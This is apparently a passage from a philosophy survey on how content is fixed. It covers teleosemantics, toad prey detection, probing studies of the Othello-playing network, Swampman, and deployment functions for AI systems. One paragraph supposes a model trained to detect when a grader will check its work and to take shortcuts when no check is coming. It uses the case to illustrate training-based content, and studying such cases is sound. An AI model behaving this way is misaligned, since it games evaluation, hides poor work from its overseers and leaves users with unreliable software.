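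Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same mathematical function, a dot product, and that the researchers distinguish the cells by what they represent. Egan could reply that a dot product with (1, 0) is a different function from a dot product with (0, 1). Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, and that they make sense only because they correspond to features of faces. That is true, but Egan's explanations already include facts about what cells reliably respond to, so Heemskerk needs to show that these facts amount to content.

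Experimenters can often decode more from a cell's firing than the rest of the brain can. Suppose that a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the cells receiving its signals respond to every rate above 50 as they do to 50. An experimenter could use the neuron's firing rate to tell green from blue, but the rest of the animal's brain could not. Heemskerk proposes that a state's content is limited by what the system can detect and by what later stages can recover from the signal. A change in that content would then make a difference to the system, and a scientist could not choose the content merely for convenience.

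Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the firing of about 200 cells, which shows that the information is available. Heemskerk acknowledges that further testing is needed to establish whether the monkey's brain recovers it in the same way. Heemskerk also says little about error. If content depends only on what a system can now detect and decode, a damaged system may simply have different content. Heemskerk could therefore be right that content is more than a gloss without establishing the selected functions that Neander's third premise requires.

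Heemskerk mentions the toad only briefly, as an animal that may be able to decode the presence of little black dots but not of flies. The physiology suggests that even the claim about dots needs checking. T5(2) cells fire weakly when a strip has the wrong shape, but they also fire less when the toad is inattentive. If the motor regions that receive their signals cannot separate these two causes, they cannot recover the object's shape from one cell's firing rate. They might still recover it from many cells together, or with the help of other signals about the toad's own state. Ewert's recordings show how closely T5(2) firing matches what toads hunt, but applying Heemskerk's test would also require recordings from the motor regions.

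## Whether training gives AI systems representational functions, 2018 to 2026

Neander and Millikan both hold that content depends on functions, and that these functions require a history of selection. Artificial neural networks did not evolve by natural selection, so if that were the only source of such functions, nothing inside a network would represent anything. But training shapes a network's inner workings, and several philosophers have argued that it can give parts of the network functions, much as natural selection gave functions to parts of a toad.

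### How training resembles natural selection

A network passes its input through layers of simple units. Numbers called *weights* set how strongly the units affect one another. The pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer, the layer's *activations*, is the usual candidate for a representation. The weights start out random. To train a network that predicts the next symbol in a sequence, engineers measure its error, or *loss*, as

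*L* = −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the symbol that actually came next. If *p* was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if *p* was 0.5, it is about 0.7. A procedure called *gradient descent* then adjusts each weight *w*:

new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*.

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* rises, and η is a small number that limits the size of the adjustment. Each weight therefore moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

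Suppose some activity in a middle layer happens to correlate with a fact that affects which symbol comes next. Connections that use this activity lower the loss, so training strengthens them, along with the connections that produce the activity. After many such adjustments, the network has this activity because it lowered the loss, much as toads have T5(2) cells because the cells helped feed their ancestors.

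In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein defend this comparison. In the version published in 2026, they identify one crucial difference: mutations are random, while gradient descent adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

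The weights that survive training have repeatedly helped lower the loss. After each adjustment, the new weights take part in later predictions, and training strengthens or reverses the change according to the results. One might still object that natural selection keeps variants that have already proved useful, whereas gradient descent calculates a change before the network has tried it, but this difference applies only to a single adjustment.

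Most teleosemantic theories already counted learning as a source of functions. On Millikan's theory, a learned behaviour can derive its function from the evolved function of the learning mechanism. This does not apply to an artificial network, whose learning mechanism did not evolve. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argued that learning from feedback can also establish a function directly. If a person earns points for pressing F when one image appears and J when another does, they come to press F at the first image because doing so earned points. This explanation holds whether or not points ever helped anyone's ancestors. A rat's learned habit of pressing a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain acquires a function in the same way, though the habit does nothing for the rat's survival.

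In Shea's terms, an outcome is a *stabilized function* of a system if producing it has contributed systematically to one of three things:

1. the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
2. the system's own disposition to produce it, through learning;
3. the system's persistence, if the system is an organism.

A *task function* must also be robust, which roughly means that the system can produce the outcome from different starting points and in different conditions. Shea allows deliberate design to substitute for stabilization, but does not use design to explain where content originally comes from, because design depends on what a designer already has in mind.

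Only the clause about persistence mentions organisms, so a trained network can apparently satisfy the clause about learning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats training as a form of selection through learning. It is harder to say what training selects for. A toad's ancestors got a meal when they snapped at the right thing, whereas a network that predicts text lowers its loss only by predicting the right symbol.

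### How a language model's states could be about the world

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mostly from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether anything in such a model can be about the world, independently of how people interpret it. They adapt a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 for older AI systems. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up a word, but will find only more words they don't know. A language model seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors (lists of numbers).

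The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), draws two conditions from teleosemantics. A system's states must have appropriate causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. This is close to Neander's approach, but the article aims to state what the main theories share and does not adopt her analysis.

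The informational condition is the easier one to meet. Language models have no direct contact with most of what people write about, but the text they learn from comes from people who do. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because what others have said and written connects their thoughts to it. A model's states may be connected to uranium in a similar way.

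Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states also have the right function. They distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next piece of text, from *ultimate* functions that it performs by doing so, and give two arguments that an ultimate function can concern the world.

Their main argument is about *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable. This process therefore keeps internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The argument doesn't require the model to be very accurate. A state can have the function of carrying information about uranium and sometimes fail to perform it, and the model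 may then say something false about uranium.

They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough by itself in some domains. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation described than by memorising the descriptions. Training should therefore favour states that track the situation, at least where the text depends on it in a regular way.

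Both arguments rely on history, so they have a consequence familiar from teleosemantics. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. It would produce the same text, but its states would not be about anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion from a broader survey. They list five conditions that philosophers have placed on representations: a representation must carry information, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, share a structure with what it represents, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. Their evidence for several of the conditions comes from a network that learned to play a board game, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also use as their main example of text prediction.

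### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Four discs start in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The network had no information about the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random.

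Training might favour states that track the board because they could help a network reduce its loss. Suppose that ten moves are legal and equally likely. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 60 playable squares would have a loss of ln 60, or about 4.1. A network that divided its probability evenly among the ten legal moves would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, the lowest average loss possible when the move is chosen at random. To find the legal moves, it would need something that served as a record of the board.

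The network's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time after training on synthetic games and 5.17 per cent after training on championship games, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check whether the network had memorised games, the team removed every game with the opening move C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained it again. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

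The team then looked for the board in the network's activations using *probes*, small separate classifiers trained to predict the state of each square from the activations. A *linear* probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on a network with random weights.

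A successful probe does not prove that the network uses a record of the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might encode only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from that list using the rules. So Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe output a different colour for one square, then checked whether the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

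In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description of the same network's activations. They trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. These probes were right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer, while linear probes for black, white and empty never did better than 75 per cent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so to find a disc's colour a probe has to combine its status with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

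Nanda and colleagues could then change a square by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. They tested this on 1,000 unfinished games by counting how many of the network's top predictions were illegal on the altered board and how many legal moves those predictions left out.

| Intervention | Average errors after changing a disc's colour | Average errors after removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
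| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding one vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

These experiments resemble the electrical stimulation that makes a toad snap when no prey is present, but they are much more precise, because researchers can change one square and the predictions change as expected.

### What later work changed

Nanda and colleagues found that, contrary to the first account, the network does not always work out the complete board before it chooses legal moves. From about move 30 onward, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough at that stage, because fewer squares remain empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. The network still used the board in late positions, since changing its representation of the board changed its predictions, with an average of 0.112 errors.

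Goldstein and Levinstein also cite later work by Lin and others (2024), which suggests that the network uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few, to get from the board to its moves. Each rule applies to particular positions. This matters more for whether the network reasons as people do than for whether it represents the board, because a large collection of narrow rules can still take the board as its input.

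A more serious result comes from a study by Vafa and others, described in Cao, Hindupur and Ba's *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which compared networks trained on synthetic and championship games. The championship network sometimes predicted a move after one sequence but not after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on synthetic games did not have this problem. If a state stands for a position on the board, it should not matter which moves led to that position. So the evidence for a representation of the board is good for the network trained on synthetic games and considerably weaker for the championship network, although only the championship network learned from games people had played.

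*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of models on Othello and reports more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the original network assigns to illegal moves, which rises during the game to about 7 per cent at move 58. The earlier figure of 0.01 per cent counted only the network's top prediction, so the two results are consistent. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can decode from the activations whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke.

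### Neander and Millikan on the Othello network

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the network's states have the function of carrying information about the board, but they do not work out what Neander's and Millikan's theories would each imply. Neither theory was designed for a network like this, so the answers that follow are extrapolations that a defender of either theory might dispute.

The probe reads one state as "D3 is mine", which means that the player about to move has a disc on D3. For Neander, the early layers would count as this state's producer. Her theory covers only sensory and perceptual systems, so we first have to grant that layers that take in a list of moves are enough like a sensory system. We can then ask whether training favoured them for responding to the board by responding to the move symbols, just as ancestral toads responded to prey by responding to light.

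The comparison fails because the current board does not cause the symbols. When a player puts a disc on D3, that move changes the board and also leads someone to write "D3" in the record, which causes the network's state. Earlier positions affected the players' choice of moves, but the position after the latest move is an effect of the moves, not a cause of the record. Neander requires a perceptual state to be a response to what it represents, so on her theory the network's state cannot represent the current position. At most, it represents something about the moves, such as *the moves so far are of a kind that leaves D3 with the player to move*.

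As with Ganson's example of roundness and distance, a defender of Neander could accept a reliable correlation in place of a cause. The state could then represent the board, but accepting correlations would weaken Neander's case against *food*.

Millikan's theory gives a different result. The later layers are the consumer, and their function is to give high probability to the next move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its model of the board and then using it to predict legal moves, which fits the division into producer and consumer well. Suppose the opponent has discs on D4 and D5, and D6 is empty. If D3 is "mine", D6 is a legal move, because a disc there would trap the opponent's two discs. Raising the probability of D6 lowered the loss in training because, in the games in question, D3 belonged to the player to move.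 The mapping rule therefore pairs the state with that condition, and the state's content is *D3 holds a disc of the player to move*.

| Candidate content | Does it cause the state? | Why did it matter to the later layers' success? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the record | Yes | They recorded the moves |
| Moves played | Yes | They determined the position |
| Current position | No | It determined which moves were legal |

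A player's mistake can create a case like that of the toad's cardboard strip. Suppose a player forgets to turn over a trapped disc on D3, and nobody notices. The record of moves is accurate, but the network's state corresponds to a board on which D3 belongs to one player, while the disc there still shows the other's colour. On Millikan's theory the state is false, which explains why the network then predicts moves that are not available on the actual board. On Neander's theory the state is true, because the moves were of the kind it represents, and it was the player who made the error.

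Millikan's answer seems more natural here than for the toad, partly because the later layers use the same state in many ways. Whether D3 is "mine" affects the legality of moves in several directions, and *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, a post about the network, suggests that many later circuits use a single model of the board. If Bergman is right that having many uses helps make a content definite, the Othello network's representation may be more definite than the toad's in this one respect.

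It is less clear that the network represents anything outside language. The synthetic games had no physical discs, only positions that followed from a program's moves. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, in that they allow some sequences of moves and forbid others. A network that learns a grammar has learned the structure behind the sequences, but that is weak evidence that a model trained on ordinary text will represent physical things.

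"Mine" is also somewhat indeterminate. Nanda and colleagues labelled black discs "mine" at odd-numbered moves and white discs "mine" at even-numbered ones. The discs labelled "mine" normally belong to the player whose turn it is, but a missed turn breaks this pattern. Games with missed turns could therefore help to show whether the network tracks whose turn it is or only whether the move number is odd.

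### Whether fine-tuning selects for truth or for agreement

Most language models have no fixed set of rules like Othello's to learn from, so the argument from fine-tuning matters more for them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses teleosemantics to challenge that argument. The paper argues that when models are trained only to predict text, their states represent statistics about which words occur together. It also argues that fine-tuning then redirects those states toward human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's ratings of a model's answers.

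The paper and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that we should look for functions in training, and that fine-tuning changes what a model's states represent. They disagree about what fine-tuning selects for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that the judges in the example prefer true answers, but judges can prefer only answers they believe to be true. If most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will make "Sydney" more probable and "Canberra" less so.

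Suppose that judges assess 100 pairs of answers and are right about 95. Training rewards agreement with the judges in all 100 cases and rewards truth in 95. Similarly, the toad's cells responded to worm-like shapes every time, and the shapes were usually food. If selection can favour only a sensitivity that affected the outcome, the judges' beliefs seem a better candidate than the facts for what the system represents, because the facts affected the reward only through those beliefs.

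Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the system responded to the facts by responding to the judges' beliefs, just as the toad responded to prey by responding to light. But the toad's response to light helped it because the light came from prey, whereas the system was rewarded for agreeing with the judges whether or not they were right. The engineers who hired the judges presumably wanted true answers, but that concerns what they designed the system to do, not what its training rewarded.

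A better reply depends on the kind of mistake judges make. If their five errors have nothing in common, a network can't learn to predict them, so states that track the facts will do about as well as any others it could acquire. But a network can learn a misconception that the judges share. The ICML paper's conclusion is therefore most convincing for topics on which people are wrong in the same way. Where errors are few and scattered, the training history fits *true* and *what people believe* almost equally well, which is the kind of indeterminacy Fodor complained about.

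Other critics think fine-tuning changes less than either side supposes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models learn to predict tokens, which are small units of text, throughout training, and that any implicit beliefs they might have concern statistical correlations between tokens. But a system's outputs do not settle what it was selected to do. A toad's snap, for example, always consists of muscle contractions, but its function is to catch food.

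Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to feed and flee, while language models only have to produce adequate language. On this view, the models' connection to the world comes from the people who rate them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's uranium example partly answers this objection, since people also get such connections from others. It shows that an indirect connection can satisfy the informational condition, but not that the ratings select for truth.

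The objection about beliefs does not apply where the feedback comes from the world. If an automatic test runs a program that a model has written, the reward depends on what the program does, whatever anyone believes about it. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe robots whose training combines images, language, the positions of the robot's parts, and records of movement. They argue that training keeps some of these robots' states because they help to choose actions that bring about a certain result. Such cases are closer to the toad's, but they raise the same problem, since a state that helped a robot to grasp cups might represent *cup* or only the visible features by which the robot found them.

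The ICML paper also argues that a system can deal competently with the world without having representations directed at it, at least when the competence is understanding. If Neander is right, something similar is true of feeding, because a toad eats well even though its visual state represents only a moving shape. A model whose states represented only human beliefs could likewise answer most questions correctly if most of those beliefs were true, so correct answers would be poor evidence that its states are about the world.

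In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the best theory of content for artificial networks may differ substantially from those philosophers developed for animals. Many current systems combine a language model with memory, software tools and planning components, and it is unclear whether the model, one of the other components or the whole system has the content. The contents may also not match human concepts, because networks learn under such different pressures. In a mild example, researchers first probed the Othello network for black and white discs, the categories a person watching the game would use. Their linear probes did poorly because the network classified discs by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

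## Competence, use and design as alternatives to selection history, 2014 to 2026

Coelho Mollo and Millière's untrained network, whose weights match a trained model's by chance, resembles Swampman, a human replica that philosophers have argued over since Donald Davidson imagined it in 1987. In Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. The replica moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference.

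Davidson denied that the replica, Swampman, had any thoughts. His reason, quoted in Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996), was that it "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". Other philosophers used the story to object to teleosemantics. Swampman could discuss a change of career and weigh the risks, so it seems obvious that he thinks. But if content depends on selected functions, none of his states has content, because he has no ancestors and has learned nothing.

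A toad assembled by lightning would turn toward worms and snap at cardboard strips, and its T5(2) cells would fire like any other toad's. Neander's and Millikan's theories both imply that this firing would represent nothing. If an ordinary toad sat beside it and snapped at the same strip, Millikan would have to say that only the ordinary toad had made a mistake.

### Why teleosemanticists set Swampman aside

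Millikan replied that representations form a *real kind*, a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that what we learn about some of them is a good guide to the rest. Ewert could test 20 toads and draw conclusions about common toads because toads share an ancestry, whereas a swamp toad would resemble them only by accident. Neander argued similarly that Swampman no more belongs to the kinds that cognitive science studies than he belongs to *Homo sapiens*.

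Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H₂O. Being able to imagine a clear, drinkable liquid with some other composition does not refute that discovery. Papineau thinks our intuitions about an imaginary creature are similarly weak evidence about what representations actually consist of.

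These replies weaken the intuition but give no reason to include history in the definition. Teleosemanticists need evidence that representation depends on selection, comparable to the evidence chemists had that water is H₂O. Egan denies that cognitive science provides such evidence.

Shea makes a smaller concession. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), he accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but he counts learning as a source of functions. A swamp toad that learned to hunt an experimenter's hand could therefore represent something within days.

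### Richmond's two laboratories

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, agrees with Millikan that we cannot assume that Swampman has representations. But Richmond thinks the story can still show how cognitive science works, in the way that cardboard shows how toads hunt. Experimenters use a cardboard strip, though it is not prey, because it lacks almost everything about a worm except its shape and movement. If the toad still turns toward it, the missing features were not needed. Swampman lacks only Davidson's history, so we can ask whether explanations of Davidson's abilities need that history.

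Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, with neither team knowing which man it has. Both teams measure reaction times, scan brains and build models of memory and navigation, and Richmond sees no way in which the Swampman team would do worse. If so, the teams' explanations do not rely on selection history. Teleosemanticists themselves say that we should define representation by its role in such explanations. If they are right, we should leave selection history out of the definition.

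A teleosemanticist might object that even Swampman acquires some history by learning things on the way to the laboratory. Richmond replies that we can imagine him arriving sooner, before he has learned anything. Richmond also points out that the same philosophers take the kimu seriously, although kimu are imaginary too.

The argument is strongest against Neander's claim that cognitive scientists rely on selected functions. Its implications for error are less clear. Suppose lightning creates a copy of a toad with pretectal damage. Physiologists who did not know the copy's origin would compare it with healthy toads and so call its circuit faulty. Millikan could reply that only shared ancestry justifies this comparison. That may be true, but ancestry would then be a reason to trust the comparison, not part of what it means for the cells to represent something.

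### Functions without a past

Richmond's argument does not apply to theories on which functions do not depend on selection. One is the *modal* theory that Bence Nanay defends in *Function, modality, mental content* (2011), on which facts about what is possible determine the function of a particular organ. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness in situations close to the actual one. On this theory, a swamp toad's tongue would have the function of catching food from the start.

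Nanay drops history partly because the usual definition of function appears circular. As Kiritani describes the objection, the definition explains an organ's function by what earlier organs of the same type did, so it needs an independent way to sort organs into types. If we call a malformed organ a heart because it is supposed to pump, we have already assumed its function.

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, applies the modal theory to mental content. (An *etiological* function is one that depends on history, as selected functions do.) It is difficult to say which possible situations count as close. When a toad in a garden responds to something worm-shaped, it usually gets a meal. In a laboratory stocked only with cardboard, it goes hungry in the closest situations in which it responds to worm-like shapes. Its visual system would then seem to lose the function of responding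 to those shapes when the toad is carried indoors. We could count only situations in the toad's normal surroundings, but the obvious reason to call the garden normal is that toads evolved in places like it.

In *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, Artiga objects that the modal theory does not describe the property scientists attribute when they say what an organ is for.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Corey Maley take a function to be roughly a stable contribution that a trait makes to a goal such as survival, in organisms of the relevant population. In *Situated Neural Representations* (2022), Piccinini also argues that explaining cognition by neural representations is compatible with stressing an animal's body and surroundings. This account of function deals better with damage, because other toads provide the standard. When a toad's pretectum is damaged, its brain fails to do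 what toads' brains regularly do to keep them fed. But the standard applies to a damaged swamp toad only if it counts as a toad, which brings back the problem of sorting things into types.

Neither theory settles the dispute between *food* and *worm-like shape*. The toad's visual system now contributes to its survival by responding to worm-like shapes, and these responses help because the shapes are usually food. Leaving out selection history does not remove the chain of effects that Neander described in her antelope example.

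### Buckner's forward-looking theory

Many brains and artificial networks may learn by predicting their next inputs and revising themselves when the predictions fail. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) proposes that a representation's content is whatever property this learning would probably make it track better, if learning revised it at all.

Suppose an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers, and when it hears no quack, it gives quacking more weight in future. On Buckner's theory, its representation already meant *duck* when it saw the decoy, because its learning was leading it to distinguish ducks from decoys, even though it could not yet do so. The animal can learn this way without knowing in advance what ducks are, as long as it notices that its expectations have failed.

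This gives a reason to attribute *duck* and not merely *duck-like appearance*, and it suggests experiments. In 2016 Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner tested whether ravens represent *seeing* or only the direction of another bird's gaze. They trained ravens to steal food after watching through a peephole as an experimenter hid it. The ravens then hid their own food beside a peephole while recorded sounds of another raven played on the far side. They guarded the food as they did when another raven was in full view, although there was no gaze to follow. Buckner takes this flexible use of a new cue as evidence that the ravens represented *seeing*.

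Buckner holds that if frogs go on snapping at pellets forever, they lack this kind of content, though they may have a simpler kind that comes from evolution. Toads are a less clear case. They eventually ignore a dummy they have seen many times, but this may be due to repetition alone. An experimenter could test this by giving half the toads a mealworm after each snap at a dummy and the others nothing. If the unfed toads gave up much sooner, they would seem to be correcting a mistake about food.

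Buckner's theory still depends partly on functions, because its definition refers to *properly functioning* error correction. It is also hard to apply to a language model whose weights no longer change in use. We can ask how further learning would revise the model, but the answer may depend on the training data. More text might push a state toward what people write, while the results of experiments might push it toward the facts. Buckner excludes learning from an outside teacher, since the teacher would already have to know the right content. For a text-only model, that leaves mainly text prediction, which may or may not favour states about the world.

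### Deployment functions and Roman concrete

AI systems differ from toads in having makers and users with purposes of their own. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, bases the content of their states on those purposes. (*Metasemantics* is the study of what gives things their meaning.) The proposal has two parts:

1. A system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that.
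2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the whole system.

A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only text prediction. If one of its internal states helps it answer by carrying information about capital cities, then carrying that information is the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so.

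Hurshman objected in 2024 that the parts of a neural network cannot get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers do not know what the parts do. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals had the function of forming plates because that is how they helped the concrete survive.

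The example supports the claim that a part can serve a purpose without anyone understanding how, but it is less helpful about parts that fail. By the second definition, a component has the function of doing F if it contributes by doing F, and a permanently broken component makes no such contribution. The paper describes it as failing to make its "characteristic contribution", but something has to determine which contribution is characteristic. A component's usual behaviour can determine this if it errs only occasionally, but the definition gives no standard for a component that never worked.

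The proposal also relies on the content of human intentions without explaining it. This is acceptable in a theory of AI systems, but deployment functions therefore cannot explain how a toad's brain, or a designer's, came to represent anything.

### One set of weights, two uses

The paper argues against using training history to determine what a model represents, mainly because researchers who study the insides of AI models want to explain how the models perform the tasks we use them for now. A model whose use changes while its weights stay the same is a good test of this argument.

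Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". Suppose that one company uses the model to answer factual questions, while another uses an exact copy to predict what people will write in a quiz. The state that produces "Warsaw" is false in the first copy, where its deployment function is to carry information about Poland's capital, but true in the second, where its function is to carry information about what people believe.

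If both companies send their questions to a single copy, the content of its states changes from one request to the next. But on a theory based on training history, the states have the same content for every request, whatever that content is.

It is not absurd for content to change with use. Whether the answer lets a customer down depends on what the customer wanted, and deployment functions capture this well. But the two copies give the same response to every input, and altering the state would change their answers in the same way. A researcher who wants to know how the model arrives at "Warsaw" needs an explanation that applies to both.

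Training history also seems to explain some unwanted behaviour better. Suppose a model got higher scores in training by detecting when a grader would check its work and taking shortcuts when no check was coming. A state that tracks checking helped raise those scores, so training could have given it the function of tracking checking. But users deployed the model to write reliable software, and the state doesn't help with that, so on the proposed definition it has no deployment function and no content based on one. Yet the paper lists predicting failures among the aims of interpretability research, and a researcher with that aim would want to know that the model represents whether anyone is checking.

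### From success to some representation

By late 2026 AI systems clearly had impressive abilities, such as writing long mathematical proofs that a computer checked step by step. People draw several conclusions about a system's internal states from such successes. The most modest is that the system has representations of some kind.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, considers the main alternative to the view that a model uses representations, which is that it has memorised a vast table of inputs and suitable outputs. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries and is no help with 13 × 12. So one test is to give the model problems unlike any it could have memorised.

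Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model 60 examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed all the pairings but kept the relations between the colours the same, so that memorised pairs would be useless. The model scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairings at random, so it had apparently used the structure of the colour space.

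But Yetman argues that no behaviour, however flexible, *proves* that a system has representations. Suppose Maha has to collect her children from school on her drive home from work, by a route she has never taken. If she gets home with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. If she fails, she may still have had a map and found the roads closed.

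Yetman therefore looks inside the system, and proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The first condition uses the statistical measure

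*I*(*R*; *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *z*),

where *H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about the state *R*, and *H*(*R* | *z*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the feature *z*. If the state is equally likely to be on or off, and knowing the feature settles which, then *I* is 1 bit. If the two are unrelated, it is 0.

Probes can test whether information is present in a system's internal state and easy to extract. To test whether the system uses that information, researchers have to change the state and see whether behaviour changes to match, as they did with the Othello network. If behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because a second state may do the same job. Researchers can check for this by disabling each state separately and then both together.

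Yetman does not require that a representation be able to misrepresent, and leaves open how its content is determined. Evidence that meets the four conditions therefore supports the claim that there is a representation, but does not settle what it represents, which is where Neander and Millikan disagree. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows why information alone cannot settle this. Someone who puts on glasses that reverse left and right will reach the wrong way for a cup, although their visual system carries as much information about the cup's location as it did before.

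### From success to a particular content

While an AI system produces a proof, its internal states may represent numbers, or only formal expressions and the rules for combining them. The proof would be correct and pass a computer check in either case, so we need other evidence to decide which the states represent.

Williams examines a popular kind of evidence, in which the structure of a model's states mirrors the structure of something in the world. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave language models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive, and compared the resulting patterns of activity. Similar colours tended to produce similar patterns, a *structural correspondence* that was modest but statistically significant.

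This correspondence does not show that the models represented colours. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the patterns may correspond to facts about words, which correspond to facts about colours. Correspondences are also easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents the asteroids.

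Williams argues that a correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it, and that exploitation has two parts. *Causal sensitivity* means later processing responds to the relations among the internal states. If neurons differed slightly in hue, those differences might correspond to something, but they would fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to them. *Success relevance* means the system does better at its task because its internal structure matches the structure in the world.

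A study by Merullo and colleagues (2024) suggests how to test causal sensitivity. They found a vector that a model added to its activations when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the prompt was about China could produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the other cases suggest that some models use a regular relation between their internal states for countries and those for capitals.

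Williams proposes testing success relevance by adjusting a layer so that it matches one structure better and its rival worse. For example, a layer might match the pairs of countries and their capitals, or the pairs of countries and the cities people mention most, which differ for countries such as Australia, where people mention Sydney more often than the capital. Suppose a model names 80 of 100 capitals correctly. If moving its states closer to the first set of pairs raises the score to 90, and moving them closer to the second lowers it to 70, the model was probably exploiting the facts about capitals.

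Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such an experiment. They altered models' states for cities so that the states no longer matched the cities' true locations, and the models became much worse at naming the cities' countries. But they did not test a rival structure based on words. They also scored the answers for truth, although the models were trained only to predict text.

This second limitation matters because success depends on the task. After the capital has moved, "Warsaw" is still a good answer if the model's task is to predict text, but not if its task is to state facts. Williams uses training history to decide which task a model has, and argues that fine-tuning on human ratings can make truth part of the task. A defender of deployment functions would use the model's present purpose instead. We cannot tell which of them is right from the model's performance, because we have to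 choose a standard before we can score it.

### From discrimination to limits on content

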